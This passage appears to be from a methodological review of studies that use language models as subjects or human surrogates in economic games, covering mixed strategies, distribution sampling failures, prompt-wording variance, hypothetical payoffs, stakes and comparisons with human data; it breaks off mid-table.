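In matching pennies, a predictable player loses money to an opponent who notices, so in equilibrium both players randomize, or "mix". Each player's probabilities must give the other player the same expected payoff from either option. Column earns the same for a mismatch on either side, so Row should play Top half the time, whatever k is. If Column plays Left with probability q, Row expects 100(qk + 1 − q) dollars from Top and 100(q + 2(1 − q)) from Bottom. These are equal when q = 1/k, so Column should play Left less often as Row's big prize grows.

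Foster gave the game to six models with reasoning on, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At k = 8, all six played Top in at least 95 percent of replies, although the equilibrium is to play it 50 percent of the time. Errors in applying the theory do not always explain this result. In all 16 Gemma 4 replies that Foster read, and all 12 Qwen replies, the model computed the equilibrium correctly and then argued for a single option. In one reply, Gemma wrote that an equilibrium player would be flipping a coin, and continued, "But since I have to pick one."

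People deviate in the same direction. In the original experiment by Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt, 96 percent of human subjects chose Top when the prize was large. That figure counts the choices of different people, while the model's figure counts repeated choices by one model. The match shows that Row's large prize attracts both people and the model, but not that the model resembles a population in which 4 percent of players think differently.

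At k = 2, Gemma 4 chose whichever option the prompt listed first in all 1,440 replies, and the other models did nearly the same. Foster had listed Top first in half of the prompts, so the models chose Top in about half of all replies, which matches the equilibrium. A researcher who saw only the pooled share would have concluded that all six models were randomizing skillfully.

Raising the temperature pushes a model's choices toward an even split, whatever the equilibrium is, so it does not make the model play the correct mixed strategy. When Gemma 4 answered without reasoning at k = 8, its share of Left choices rose from 28.1 to 31.7 percent as the temperature went from 0.25 to 1.5, further from the 12.5 percent that equilibrium requires.

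To separate choosing a strategy from carrying it out, Foster also removed the game and told the models to pick one letter with a given probability and another letter otherwise. When the probabilities were unequal and the models reasoned first, Haiku, Gemini, Qwen and Gemma chose the more likely letter every time, even when its stated probability was 75 percent. Reasoning doubled Qwen's average error, from 9.1 to 18.4 percentage points.

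Models that could see their own earlier choices tended to balance them. When told to choose each letter half the time over ten decisions, Gemma 4 produced exactly five of each in all 48 of its sequences. Fair coin tosses would do that in about 12. When the models could use a random number generator, the average error fell to between 0.9 and 3.0 points, about what chance alone would produce.

In matching pennies, the random number generator helped only the models that used it. Haiku requested a number in nearly every decision and came close to equilibrium, but Gemma 4 requested one in only 7 percent of decisions at the two higher prizes and played much as before. An experiment on mixing that provides no generator therefore doesn't separate whether a model tries to be unpredictable from whether it can be.

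### Describing a distribution without sampling from it

Models' failure to follow stated probabilities matters beyond games because surrogate studies depend on a similar ability. In silicon sampling, researchers give a model many personas, ask each one a survey question, and treat every reply as a draw from the answers such people would give. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested whether models can make such draws.

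Researchers asked GPT-4o 200 times, at a temperature of 1, to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. It answered A every time. When they swapped the probabilities, it answered B, so the instruction did affect its answers. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78 percent of replies, and when they ruled out 42, it gave 37 in 52 percent.

Yet GPT-4o could describe the distributions it failed to sample from. Jang and colleagues measured error as the share of probability, from 0 to 1, that would have to move to turn the model's distribution into the target. Eight prompts that asked for one draw at a time had average errors between 0.43 and 0.52, even though some named the bias or walked the model through a sampling algorithm. Two prompts that asked for the whole distribution in one reply, as a list of examples or a set of probabilities, had errors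 of 0.03.

The temperature formula shows why a higher setting would not help. A 70/30 split at temperature 1 requires a score gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. On some targets the gap was above 14, and even a gap of 14 would need a temperature of nearly 17 to produce that split. OpenAI's maximum was 2. At 17, the thousands of tokens other than A and B would also take most of the probability.

Post-training seems largely responsible. In three families of open models, the versions trained to follow instructions had average errors of 0.34 to 0.54, compared with about 0.20 for the versions that were only pretrained. OLMo-2's developers released a copy from every stage of training, and the error grew at each stage of post-training, from 0.236 to 0.442. Further pretraining of a Qwen model on trillions of tokens, mostly code, did not increase the error, so the cause is probably the kind of training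 rather than the amount.

Instruction-tuned models sometimes come close to sampling from a requested distribution, so Jang and colleagues' claim that they do not is too strong as a general rule. In their own results, the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B came within 2 percentage points of a 70/30 target. In Foster's experiment, Qwen without reasoning chose the less likely letter 14.7 percent of the time at a temperature of 1, when exact compliance would have given 17.3 percent. The collapse is common and often severe, but experimenters have to measure it for the model and prompt they use.

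### Noise is not a population

Human data in economic games vary because people differ. Some give nothing and some give half, and people who give half once tend to be generous again. When a researcher repeats a prompt to a language model, only the random draw changes between calls.

Wang and colleagues compared variation by dividing the standard deviation of choices in each of their five game roles by the range of possible choices, then averaging the results.

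| Chooser | Default temperature | Normalized spread |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.3 | 0.030 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 0.054 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.7 | 0.110 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.6 | 0.218 |
| People | – | 0.231 |

GPT-4o's answers varied less than a quarter as much as people's, and in the dictator game it gave exactly half every time. Llama's answers had nearly the same spread as people's, even though it ran at a lower temperature than GPT-4o. This similarity in spread doesn't show that Llama simulates a human population.

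Suppose half of all people always give $0 and the other half always give $50, while a model gives $0 or $50 at random. In a single game, the people and the model produce identical data. In a second game, every person gives the same amount again, but the model, in a new conversation, does so only half the time, because "subject 17" is just a label on a row of data. A researcher could not use the model to study whether generous people are also trusting, or how many people would respond to an appeal, because the data contain no generous or selfish individuals to compare.

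Personas are meant to supply these differences, and repeated calls can show whether they do. Jang and colleagues sent GPT-4o 100 combinations of a persona and an opinion question, 50 times each. For 57 of the combinations, all 50 answers were the same, so calling the same persona again adds almost no information. Real people with the same age, race, income, education, sex and party disagree, so one persona should have produced several answers.

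On 100 questions with 100 personas each, the pooled answers had an error of 0.46 against real survey results. Asking the model once per question to estimate how the public had answered reduced the error to 0.22. This is a strong reason to ask for the distribution directly when the model is used as a surrogate, at least where only the totals matter. It doesn't help when the model is used as a subject, because the model is estimating other people's answers and makes no choice itself.

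Jang and colleagues also suggest randomizing the order of the options and the phrasing of the question on each call when a study needs separate simulated respondents. This reduced the error by 21 percent. However, the added variation comes from the model's sensitivity to presentation rather than from differences of opinion between people, so the individual records remain meaningless even if the totals become more accurate.

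### What the standard error describes

Researchers usually report an average with its standard error, which estimates how much the average would typically vary if they repeated the study with a new sample. For independent observations, the standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of observations, so a thousand answers give a very small one. Whether that small error is meaningful depends on what a new sample would consist of.

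Suppose a model's average gift in a dictator game varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 12 points, and its answers to any one wording have a standard deviation of 5. A researcher who collects 1,000 answers to one wording will calculate a standard error of 5/√1000, or about 0.16. That standard error applies only to the model's average answer to that prompt at that temperature. The average for that wording could still be 12 points above or below what the model gives in dictator games generally, and collecting more answers to it would not reveal the error.

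With W wordings and n answers to each, the standard error of the model's average over all such wordings is

√(12²/W + 5²/(W × n))

The table applies this to four ways of allocating 1,000 calls. The last column is the total variance of a single answer to a random wording, 12² + 5² = 169, divided by the square of the standard error. This is the number of answers, each to a separately chosen wording, that would give the same standard error.

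| Wordings × answers each | Standard error for these wordings only | Standard error for the average over wordings | Equivalent independent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1,000 | 0.16 | 12.0 | 1.2 |
| 10 × 100 | 0.16 | 3.8 | 12 |
| 100 × 10 | 0.16 | 1.2 | 115 |
| 1,000 × 1 | 0.16 | 0.4 | 1,000 |

On these figures, a thousand answers to one wording provide little more information than one answer. Lowering the temperature makes the small standard error more misleading. At temperature zero, a model might give the same answer a thousand times. The standard error would then be zero, but the uncertainty about other wordings would still be 12 points. A study with one wording cannot estimate that uncertainty, because its data contain no differences between wordings.

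Foster used 12 versions of each prompt, varying the letters and order of the options. When Qwen played Row without reasoning at k = 8 and a base prize of $100, it chose Top in 67.3 percent of 480 replies, but the share ranged from 35 to 95 percent across the versions. The standard error is 2.1 points if all 480 replies are treated as independent, but about 5.1 points if the 12 versions are treated as the sample. For his main estimates of how choices responded to the prize, Foster clustered the standard errors by version to account for the similarity of answers to the same prompt. Those standard errors reflect uncertainty about other letters and orders, but not about other stories or tones, which he did not vary.

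Comparisons between conditions need fewer wordings if the researcher uses the same ones in both. A wording that raises gifts to strangers and friends by the same amount does not change the gap between them. If that gap has a standard deviation of only 3 points across wordings, ten wordings with 100 answers per condition give it a standard error of about 1, although the average gift still has a standard error of 3.8.

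The wordings also have to represent the wordings the claim is about. Ten light paraphrases by one author vary less than the ways users would ask the question, so the spread of answers across them will understate the real uncertainty.

A claim about language models in general needs a sample of models. Foster collected 8,640 game decisions from each open model with reasoning on, but for a general claim his sample is only six models, some of which were probably trained on much the same text. Claims about people need data from human subjects. Ten thousand calls can show very precisely what the simulation produces, but their standard error does not measure how much the simulation differs from the public.

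## Does it matter that nothing is at stake?

A language model that gives away $50 in a dictator game loses no money. Economists would normally distrust human data from a game like that. They pay participants according to their choices, because someone who loses nothing by being generous may give more than they would with real money.

### Why economists pay their subjects

The usual justification for paying participants is induced value theory, which the economist Vernon Smith set out in *Experimental economics* (1976). It holds that an experimenter can give people known preferences by paying them. In market instructions that Wang and colleagues reprint, each seller gets a sheet listing the cost of producing a commodity. A seller who gets $200 for two units that cost $190 on the sheet takes home $10 in cash. The seller produces nothing, but has a real reason to refuse less than $190 for the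 two units. Because the experimenter chose the costs, they can calculate what a theory predicts and compare it with what the sellers do.

Payment has this effect under three conditions. Subjects must always want more of it. The amount must depend on their choices in a way they understand, so a fixed fee for showing up doesn't qualify. Payment must also outweigh their other motives, such as wanting to avoid mental effort or look good.

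A short derivation shows why the subject has to want the money. Suppose the experimenter pays M(x, y) dollars for x units of one good and y units of another, and u(M) is the value of that money to the subject. The rate at which the subject will trade one good for the other is

[u′(M) × ∂M/∂x] / [u′(M) × ∂M/∂y] = (∂M/∂x) / (∂M/∂y)

Here u′(M) is the value of one more dollar, and ∂M/∂x and ∂M/∂y are the dollars gained from one more unit of each good. The value of a dollar cancels out, so the experimenter doesn't need to know how much the subject likes money. But if one more dollar is worth nothing to the subject, the left side is 0/0, and the payment creates no preference.

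Payment has a different purpose in games about fairness and risk, where the experimenter wants to measure preferences that subjects already have. Real money makes acting on those preferences costly. Giving away $5 is evidence of generosity because the giver could have kept it.

A prompt that promises a model dollars does not clearly meet any of the three conditions. The model has no use for money, so there is little reason to assume it wants more. Nobody pays, so no payment depends on its choice. And a payment that never arrives can't outweigh other influences, such as training that favors fair-sounding answers. A model might still choose as if it wanted the dollars, because its training text describes people who do or because the prompt tells it to.

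The stated payoffs define the game even when they don't work as an incentive. Without them, the model couldn't distinguish a prisoner's dilemma from any other choice between two options.

*Method in Experiment* (Smith, 2002) lists adequate payoffs among the auxiliary assumptions behind any experimental test. When people's behavior contradicts a theory, the theory may be wrong, or the payoffs may have been too small. Results from unpaid models are always open to the second explanation.

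### What real money changes in people

According to Wang and colleagues, the evidence is inconclusive on whether people behave differently when real money is at stake. *Paying £1(£5) or nothing in dictator games* (2026) tested this in an online experiment with 1,195 people. The researchers expected real money to make choices more alike, but hypothetical choices varied less because they clustered around the even split. The same pattern appeared in a replication with 308 people and £5 at stake. Real money made people more selfish when the sum was £5 but had no significant effect when it was £1.

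A further study of 299 people suggests why the differences are often small. Many people who read standard instructions for a hypothetical payment still expected to receive money. Only a blunt statement that the money was not real cleared up the confusion. Some experiments that appear to compare paid and unpaid subjects may therefore compare two groups that both expect payment.

In Wang and colleagues' dictator game, GPT-4o always split the money evenly. People also cluster around the even split when it costs them nothing, so the lack of stakes could explain some of the model's uniformity. The resemblance is only suggestive, because nobody can test this explanation by paying GPT-4o.

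### Promising a model money

Economists often measure effort by paying people according to their results on dull tasks. Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, gave eight such tasks to 23 models, including counting zeros in a table, solving small Sudoku puzzles and copying distorted text. Each model did each task 20 times per condition. The models got 68.6 percent right when promised $0.50 for each correct answer and 68.1 percent when told there was no payment. When also told they were human participants, they got 68.6 percent right with or without the promise of payment.

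With 3,680 answers in each condition, an average gain of more than about 3 percentage points would have been hard to miss. The models also had room to improve, since they solved only about a quarter of the Sudoku puzzles. But every prompt, even those without a bonus, contained an instruction to be as accurate as possible, so the bonus only gave the models a second reason to do so.

Belotti and colleagues argue that a model cannot adjust its effort because each query triggers a fixed computation. But models that reason before answering can vary how much they write. The experiment left little room for this variation because it set reasoning to high where it was adjustable and cut off replies at 2,048 tokens. A more direct test of effort would compare how much the models wrote with and without the bonus. Another test would offer a reward that the model had already chosen over alternatives, since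 there is no evidence that these models wanted the fifty-cent bonus.

Wang and colleagues removed the payment rule from their budget tasks, in which a model repeatedly divides 100 points between two accounts. The consistency score (CCEI) hardly changed for any of the four models. The only significant difference in the risk tasks was a fall of 0.004 for GPT-4o. However, they also changed the instruction in the risk prompt from maximizing the model's payoff to choosing what it liked most. The score measures only consistency, so it would not detect a change in how cautiously a model invests.

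Multiplying the stakes by 1,000 lowered Qwen2.5-7B's consistency score in the risk tasks from 0.980 to 0.802. Higher stakes would give a person more reason to choose carefully, so the score probably fell because this small model handled large numbers badly.

### Larger sums

Experimenters can give a model stakes that would be too expensive to offer people, because the money exists only in the prompt. In the best-known human study of high stakes in the ultimatum game, Steffen Andersen and colleagues had 916 people in villages in Northeast India play for sums from 20 to 20,000 rupees. The largest sum was worth about 1,600 hours of local wages. As the stakes rose, proposers offered a smaller share and responders rejected low offers less often.

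Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) repeated the proposer's part with ten models in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*. They added a stake of 200,000 rupees and a dictator version, and asked each model 150 times per condition. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro steadily reduced the share it offered as the stakes rose. In a regression across all the stakes, the share fell for most models, but less steeply than in the human data.

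Five of the ten models did not consistently offer more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game. This is hard to explain for a player who wants money, because the threat of rejection in the ultimatum game is an additional reason to be generous. Most models also offered less when the prompt said they already had 493 rupees, whereas earlier earnings had made no significant difference to the villagers' offers.

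In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) had six models divide sums of $10 to $10,000 in the ultimatum game. For each tenfold increase in the sum, the share offered fell by 5 to 13 percentage points in four models and rose by about 6 points in Google's Gemma 3. GPT-5 mini's offers hardly changed, averaging about 7.5 percent of the sum.

Who owned the money affected Llama 3.3 70B's offers much more than the amount did. The model offered about 92 percent when it divided $10 with another AI on its own behalf, but recommended offering about 20 percent when it advised a person facing an AI. One interpretation is that the model treats money as valuable only when it belongs to someone who can use it. The advice is probably the more relevant result for a company that wants an agent to bargain with its funds.

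Risk attitudes also vary with the stakes. Mikaelson and colleagues offered gambles with average values from $10 to $10 million and measured how far below the average each model's certainty equivalent fell. The gap grew from roughly zero to 8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 5 to 15 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and from 10 to 24 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. Two smaller models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4 percent of risk-neutral at all stakes.

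The economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury found in 2002 that people also become more cautious as real stakes grow. The larger models show the same pattern with no real stakes. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that the models may be reproducing human behavior from their training text, or that post-training may have made them more careful with decisions that look serious. A model's caution over $10 million is therefore poor evidence that it has anything at stake.

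### The same game in different units

Multiplying every payoff in a game by the same positive number does not change which option is best. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) used this fact in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*. In each game, two copies of a model played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with penalties instead of rewards. Each was penalized 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector had no penalty and the other player had a penalty of 10. The researchers multiplied these penalties by each of ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000. They ran 10,000 games in five languages and told each player that it was either cooperative or selfish.

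If a player cares only about the penalties, and the way the numbers are written doesn't affect its choice, rescaling should make no difference. The table shows how much cooperation varied across the ten scales. The last two columns give, in percentage points, the cooperation rate of players told they were cooperative minus that of players told they were selfish.

| Model | Lowest cooperation | Highest cooperation | Persona difference, factors 0.01 and 0.1 | Persona difference, factors 0.25 and above |
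|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.1% | 45.2% | −22.2 | +20.7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 39.9% | 49.4% | −91.1 | −67.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.2% | 87.2% | −45.6 | +22.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% | 68.0% | −13.5 | +1.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% | 91.0% | −44.1 | −30.3 |

Grok's cooperation rate varied by 63.6 percentage points, so a study that used only one set of payoffs could have portrayed it as either ruthless or highly cooperative. Chance alone would produce some gap between the highest and lowest rates, but shuffling the scale labels among the games showed that it could not plausibly explain the size of the gap for any of the five models.

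The persona results suggest that some models may have misread the game. When the penalties were very small, all five models cooperated more if told they were selfish, and Qwen did so by a very large margin. Han and colleagues leave the cause open, but reading the penalties as rewards would produce this reversal. The cooperative option would then earn a player 10 instead of 6 if the other player defected, and 2 instead of 0 if the other cooperated, so a selfish player would choose it. The Arabic and Chinese prompts encouraged this misreading by instructing players to maximize a reward.

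If a model interprets small penalties differently from large ones, some of the change in its measured cooperation comes from a change in comprehension. An experimenter could check for this by asking the model, at each penalty size, which outcome is worst for it.

### Tokens that stand for something

Since a model cannot spend dollars, Mikaelson and colleagues also tried outcomes that might matter more to an AI system. They gave nine models choices between a gamble and a sure amount of game tokens. In some versions, the prompt said the final number of tokens would determine how many extra processor cores the model or another AI received, and in others, how strongly future answers were steered toward helpful and aligned behavior. When the recipient was a person, each token was worth $10.

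All nine models except GPT-5.6 Sol responded to at least one of these consequences. Choices changed reliably in 20 of the 42 comparisons with plain tokens for the same recipient, and 18 of those changes were toward caution. Gemini 3.8 Flash did not respond to cores or steering, but it accepted 0.67 fewer tokens for certain when the tokens meant money for a person. Opus 5 became more cautious about cores and steering but not about a person's money. It was already more cautious when choosing for people, accepting 7.98 tokens in place of a gamble worth 10 on average, compared with 9.10 when choosing for itself.

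The researchers did not deliver any of these consequences or try to convince the models that they would. The results therefore show that describing a consequence can change a model's choice, but not why. A model might avoid a gamble over steering because it considers the first units more useful than later ones, or because it is careful with any decision about its own alignment.

*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, by de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), bases its prisoner's dilemma on a human study in which points earned tickets for a $30 lottery. The researchers gave models the same instructions, but the lottery had no consequence for the models. They consider the choice of suitable incentives for AI systems an open problem.

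An experimenter could make the consequences real by donating whatever the model gives away or by letting it trade with a funded account. But a model told about a donation reads the same prompt whether or not the donation takes place, so its answer depends on how it interprets the promise. Human subjects also have to trust the experimenter, and economists forbid deception partly to protect that trust. Experimenters should therefore keep the promise and also test whether the model treats it as true.

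Feedback would make a larger difference. If a trading agent can see its balance, and early losses limit what it can buy later, its choices have consequences within the task. This is true even if the agent doesn't care about money, because a smaller balance makes its assignment harder.

### Does a model need a reason to answer honestly?

Wang and colleagues argue that the lack of real payment matters less for models than for people. Experimenters use incentives to stop people from misreporting what they would do, but a model may have no reason to misreport because it may have no utility function of its own. Its answers come from what it learned in training. Wang and colleagues still recommend keeping a hypothetical payment rule, mainly to make the experiment comparable with human studies.

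Some of the problems that hypothetical stakes cause with human subjects probably don't arise with models. A model doesn't rush through a survey to finish early or exaggerate its patience to impress a laboratory assistant. But its answers can be misleading without being lies. A model trained to please, for example, might divide hypothetical money more fairly than it would divide a budget on the job. Real stakes help counteract this kind of bias in people, but nothing in a hypothetical game counteracts it in models.

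The argument also weakens the usual interpretation of the results. If the model has no utility function, its choice in a dictator game can't show how much it values another player's payoff. The choice can still show that the model tends to answer such prompts in a certain way. But that tendency may not extend to decisions that cost somebody real money, even if the model has no motive to lie.

### Models that understand a payoff and ignore it

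A model may fail to respond to a stated incentive because it doesn't identify which option pays more, has no instruction to maximize its payoff, or declines to follow one. A model that does maximize its payoff may be following the instruction without caring about the outcome, as an accountant can minimize a client's taxes without wanting the money.

Malenfant (2026) separates some of these possibilities in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*. Moral hazard here means putting too little effort into a shared project when you carry the whole burden of your effort but receive only part of the benefit. In one experiment, the model could earn 0.35 points by answering its own question, or spend k points to help a partner by finding out which of the partner's options was unsafe. The partner followed a script, so the team always succeeded if the model helped, and the model's share of that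 success was α points.

Helping therefore earned the model α − k points, compared with 0.35 for answering its own question. A model that maximized its points would help only when α was greater than 0.35 + k. At a cost of 0.10, for instance, it would help only when its share was above 0.45. Malenfant varied the share and the cost independently and collected 3,015 decisions from each model. The table shows how often three models helped when their payoff from helping was just below, equal to or just above 0.35.

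| Model | Loses 0.05 by helping | Breaks even | Gains 0.05 by helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 68.9% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 2.7% | 99.8% |

These sharp changes are good evidence that the stated payoffs affected the choices, since a general habit of helping or refusing would not switch at the predicted point. They also help explain why the $0.50 bonus had no effect on effort tasks. The bonus rewarded the answer the prompt had already asked for, while Malenfant's payoffs changed which action earned more. The models appear to have used the payoffs as information about which action to take, which they could do without wanting points.

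Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 both scored perfectly on a separate check of whether they understood the payoffs. Fable 5 still helped in 97.9 percent of the decisions where helping lost it points, and Opus 4.8 helped in 46.3 percent. Opus 4.8 helped only 14.8 percent of the time when the loss was smallest, so it must have helped more often when the loss was larger. Looking only at its near-perfect switch around the break-even point would therefore give a misleading picture of its overall behavior.

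Malenfant reports that the written explanations sometimes acknowledged the loss and prioritized keeping the partner from an unsafe choice. Because the experiment ruled out a failure to understand the payoffs, it can show that something besides points influenced these models, but not what it was. Concern for the partner would explain the choices, but so would a trained response to the word "unsafe" or a guess that the game was a test of altruism. Repeating the game with neutral words would help distinguish these possibilities.

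Fable 5 also behaved differently in the full game, where it played with another copy of itself instead of a scripted partner. It helped 55.6 percent of the time when helping was free, 5.6 percent when the cost was 0.15 and never when the cost was 0.40. This may be because helping no longer guaranteed success, and the team never succeeded at any cost level. The full game alone would suggest that Fable 5 responds strongly to private costs, while the scripted version suggests that it almost ignores them.

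### What a fine in a prompt can test

Fines work much like these payoffs. Suppose a prompt says that breaking a rule earns 30 points and always brings a fine of 20. A model that maximizes its points will break the rule for a net gain of 10. If a model correctly calculates this gain in its answer but still obeys the rule, its choice depends on something besides points. An experimenter can vary the fine to find out whether the model's choice changes, and at what amount.

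An experiment with hypothetical fines cannot show that a model fears losing anything, because the model loses nothing. A fine also signals that the experimenter disapproves of the action, and a model trained to follow instructions may respond to the disapproval alone. If a fine of 1 point deters the model as well as a fine of 1,000, the amount is probably not what deters it. Calling the same charge a fee in some runs would help to separate the effect of the charge from the effect of the disapproval.

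A fine stated in a prompt also cannot show how the model would behave where enforcement is real but nobody mentions it. An agent that files a company's tax returns may look up the penalties in a statute, or may never check. When a prompt states the fine next to the choice, the model doesn't have to look it up, so the experiment tests how the model responds to a penalty it has just read.

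## Which humans should the model be compared with?

In a dictator game with $100 to divide, GPT-3.5 gave away $35.17 on average. The model looks generous compared with the human players in *A Turing Test* (Mei, Xie and colleagues, 2023), who gave away $25.68 on average on MobLab, a platform for classroom experiments. But when the economists Iris Bohnet and Bruno Frey let dictators identify the recipients and learn something about them, they gave away 52 percent on average, which makes the model look selfish by comparison.

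The MobLab players are the closer match, because the prompt told the model only that it was paired with another player. But most of them were college and high school students, and other people may share differently. *Social preferences across different populations* describes research in which offers in dictator and ultimatum games were higher in places with more exposure to markets.

Averaging over many experiments does not remove the problem. The familiar figure of 28 percent for average giving comes from *Dictator games* (Engel, 2011), which combines experiments with different rules, including some in which dictators could take money from the other player as well as give it. Engel found no significant effect of that option, but a reanalysis by Le Zhang and Andreas Ortmann found that it lowers giving.

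The comparison also depends on how much experience the human players have with the game. People's contributions to a public goods game usually start at about half their money and then decline, so a model that always contributes 40 percent could look selfish next to first-round players and generous next to the same players ten rounds later.

### Matching the conditions

Many comparisons use human data from a different experiment. Of the fifteen studies Teo collected in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, ten took their human figures from earlier publications or existing databases, and two had no human data. People in an older experiment may have read different instructions, played for real money or practiced first. Any of these differences can produce a gap between the human and model results that the researcher attributes to the model.

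For *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recruited 360 people and gave them the same instructions as five models. In one task, a coin was hidden in one of ten red or blue boxes, and players bet part of their points on the color of that box. When the boxes were split six to four, people often bet about a quarter of their points, and they bet more as the odds improved. OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet about 90 percent regardless of the odds. Different instructions cannot explain that gap, but the models' lack of real stakes might.

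In repeated games, the number of rounds and the feedback also have to match. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) copied a public goods experiment from St. Gallen, Switzerland, in which groups of four played ten rounds. Each player received 20 tokens per round, and every token in the pool returned 0.4 tokens to each member. Teo simulated 24 groups to match the 96 people, showed the models what the others had contributed, and compared the full range of contributions in every round. People's contributions fell over time, but those of Qwen 2.5 models of every size tested stayed flat or rose, a difference that comparing only opening contributions would have missed.

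If people have to pass a comprehension check and the model doesn't, the model's misunderstanding of the rules can look like a preference. *Economic Games on the Internet* recruited 756 people but let them play only if they answered every question about the rules correctly. Nearly all of the 12 published model experiments that Wang and colleagues reviewed had no such questions.

A model experiment can closely match a human one and still give the model a different role. *GPT-3.5 altruistic advice is sensitive to reciprocal concerns* kept its prompts close to the human instructions and asked the model similar comprehension questions. But it asked the model to advise a player, so the model's answers are not directly comparable with the choices of people playing for themselves.

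### A Turing test for choices

Alan Turing proposed testing a machine by whether an interrogator could tell it from a person. Mei and colleagues adapted the idea to economic games. They drew one choice at random from a model's answers and one from the human data, then checked which was more common among people. The model wins if its choice is more common, loses if it is less common, and ties otherwise. They repeated this 10,000 times for each game. Wang and colleagues used the same method and counted a model as passing if it won or tied more than half the time.

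This test rewards giving common answers rather than behaving like a population. Suppose 40 percent of people give $50 in a dictator game, 35 percent give nothing and 25 percent give $20, for an average of $25. The table shows how four players would do against a randomly chosen person.

| Player | Wins | Ties | Loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives $50 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Always gives $0 | 25% | 35% | 40% |
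| Always gives $25 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Another randomly chosen person | 32.75% | 34.5% | 32.75% |

The player who always gives $50 never loses, and so does better than a real person, even though it gives twice the human average and never varies. The player who always gives nothing also passes under Wang and colleagues' rule. The player who always gives $25, the human average, fails every time because nobody in this population gives that amount.

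In the first round of a prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 cooperated 91.7 percent of the time and people 45.1 percent. Defecting was slightly more common among people, so GPT-4 lost a comparison when it cooperated and the person defected. It lost 50.3 percent of its comparisons and won 3.8 percent, while a model that always defected would have lost none.

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o passed in every game, although it always gave exactly half in the dictator game and always accepted as little as $1 in the ultimatum game. Llama-3.1-8B, whose answers varied about as much as people's, failed in two games, more than any other model they tested.

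Mei and colleagues acknowledge that always choosing the most common human action guarantees a win or a tie. They also describe a stricter test, in which the interrogator knows how the model tends to play, but they preferred the simpler one because Turing's interrogator has no such knowledge. In the example above, the constant player always gives $50, while a person does so 40 percent of the time. An interrogator in the stricter test who started with even odds and saw a $50 gift would put the probability that it came from the constant player at 1/1.4, or 71 percent.

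They also argue that we should expect a narrow range of answers, because asking one chatbot repeatedly is like asking one person repeatedly. This defense is fair if the claim is only that the model acts like some ordinary person. It does not help researchers who want to simulate a population, because, as Liang notes, genuine mimicry may require reproducing the differences between people.

### The 11–20 game

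*Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (Gao, Burtch and colleagues, 2024) compared the whole distributions of models' and people's answers in the original 11–20 game, in which requesting exactly one shekel less than the other player earns a bonus of 20. Eight models played 1,000 times each, and the human data came from the 108 people in the original experiment.

People typically requested 17, which takes three steps of reasoning down from 20. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and most of the other models requested 20 or 19. GPT-3.5's requests varied even more than people's. For all eight models, the distribution of requests differed from the human one by far more than chance would produce.

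The researchers then tried to close the gap.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning, or adding encouragement | Little effect on the largest models, and changes in smaller ones were mostly not toward human answers |
| Personas based on 143 Americans who had also played | No more variety and no closer match |
| Three sample answers with reasons | Models mostly copied the samples |
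| Giving GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 the original paper | Closer, but still significantly different |
| Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments | Varied answers, but not in the human pattern |
| Further training of GPT-4o on the original players' answers and reasons | No significant difference from people |

In the one success, the researchers compared GPT-4o's output with the same answers used to train it, so the result shows that the model can reproduce a distribution from its training data, but not that it can predict a new one.

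Gao and colleagues also changed the rules so that a player who requested 20 would earn the bonus if the other requested 11. People chose 19 more often in this version, but GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus answered as before. Testing a rule change is a useful addition to comparing answers within a single game, since many surrogate studies aim to predict how people will respond to a change.

Some of the failures were probably misunderstandings. In their explanations, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet sometimes reversed the bonus rule, saying that the bonus went to the player who requested one shekel more. A comprehension check could have separated those runs from runs in which the model understood the game and still chose differently from people. The models date from early 2024 or before, and Manning and Horton later came closer to human play by telling GPT-4o how many steps ahead to reason. The results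 are strong evidence against using those models with ordinary prompts, but they do not rule out better methods.

### Matching the group but not its members

A simulated group can follow the human trend even if its members do not behave like people. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, found this when they repeated a large human experiment with models. People had played a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbors in either a regular lattice, where players had four neighbors on average, or an irregular network, where they had between 2 and 16. For each neighbor, a player earned 7 points if both cooperated, 10 for defecting against a cooperator, and nothing otherwise.

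The researchers tried nine open models on the lattice and continued with a version of Llama 4, whose overall cooperation was closest to the human level. Its cooperation fell early and then leveled off, as it had with people. Because they chose the model for its fit to the human data, this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be for a model picked in advance.

The table shows the share of rounds in which players cooperated. The standard deviation, in percentage points, measures how much players differed from one another.

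| Network | People, average | People, standard deviation | Llama 4, average | Llama 4, standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
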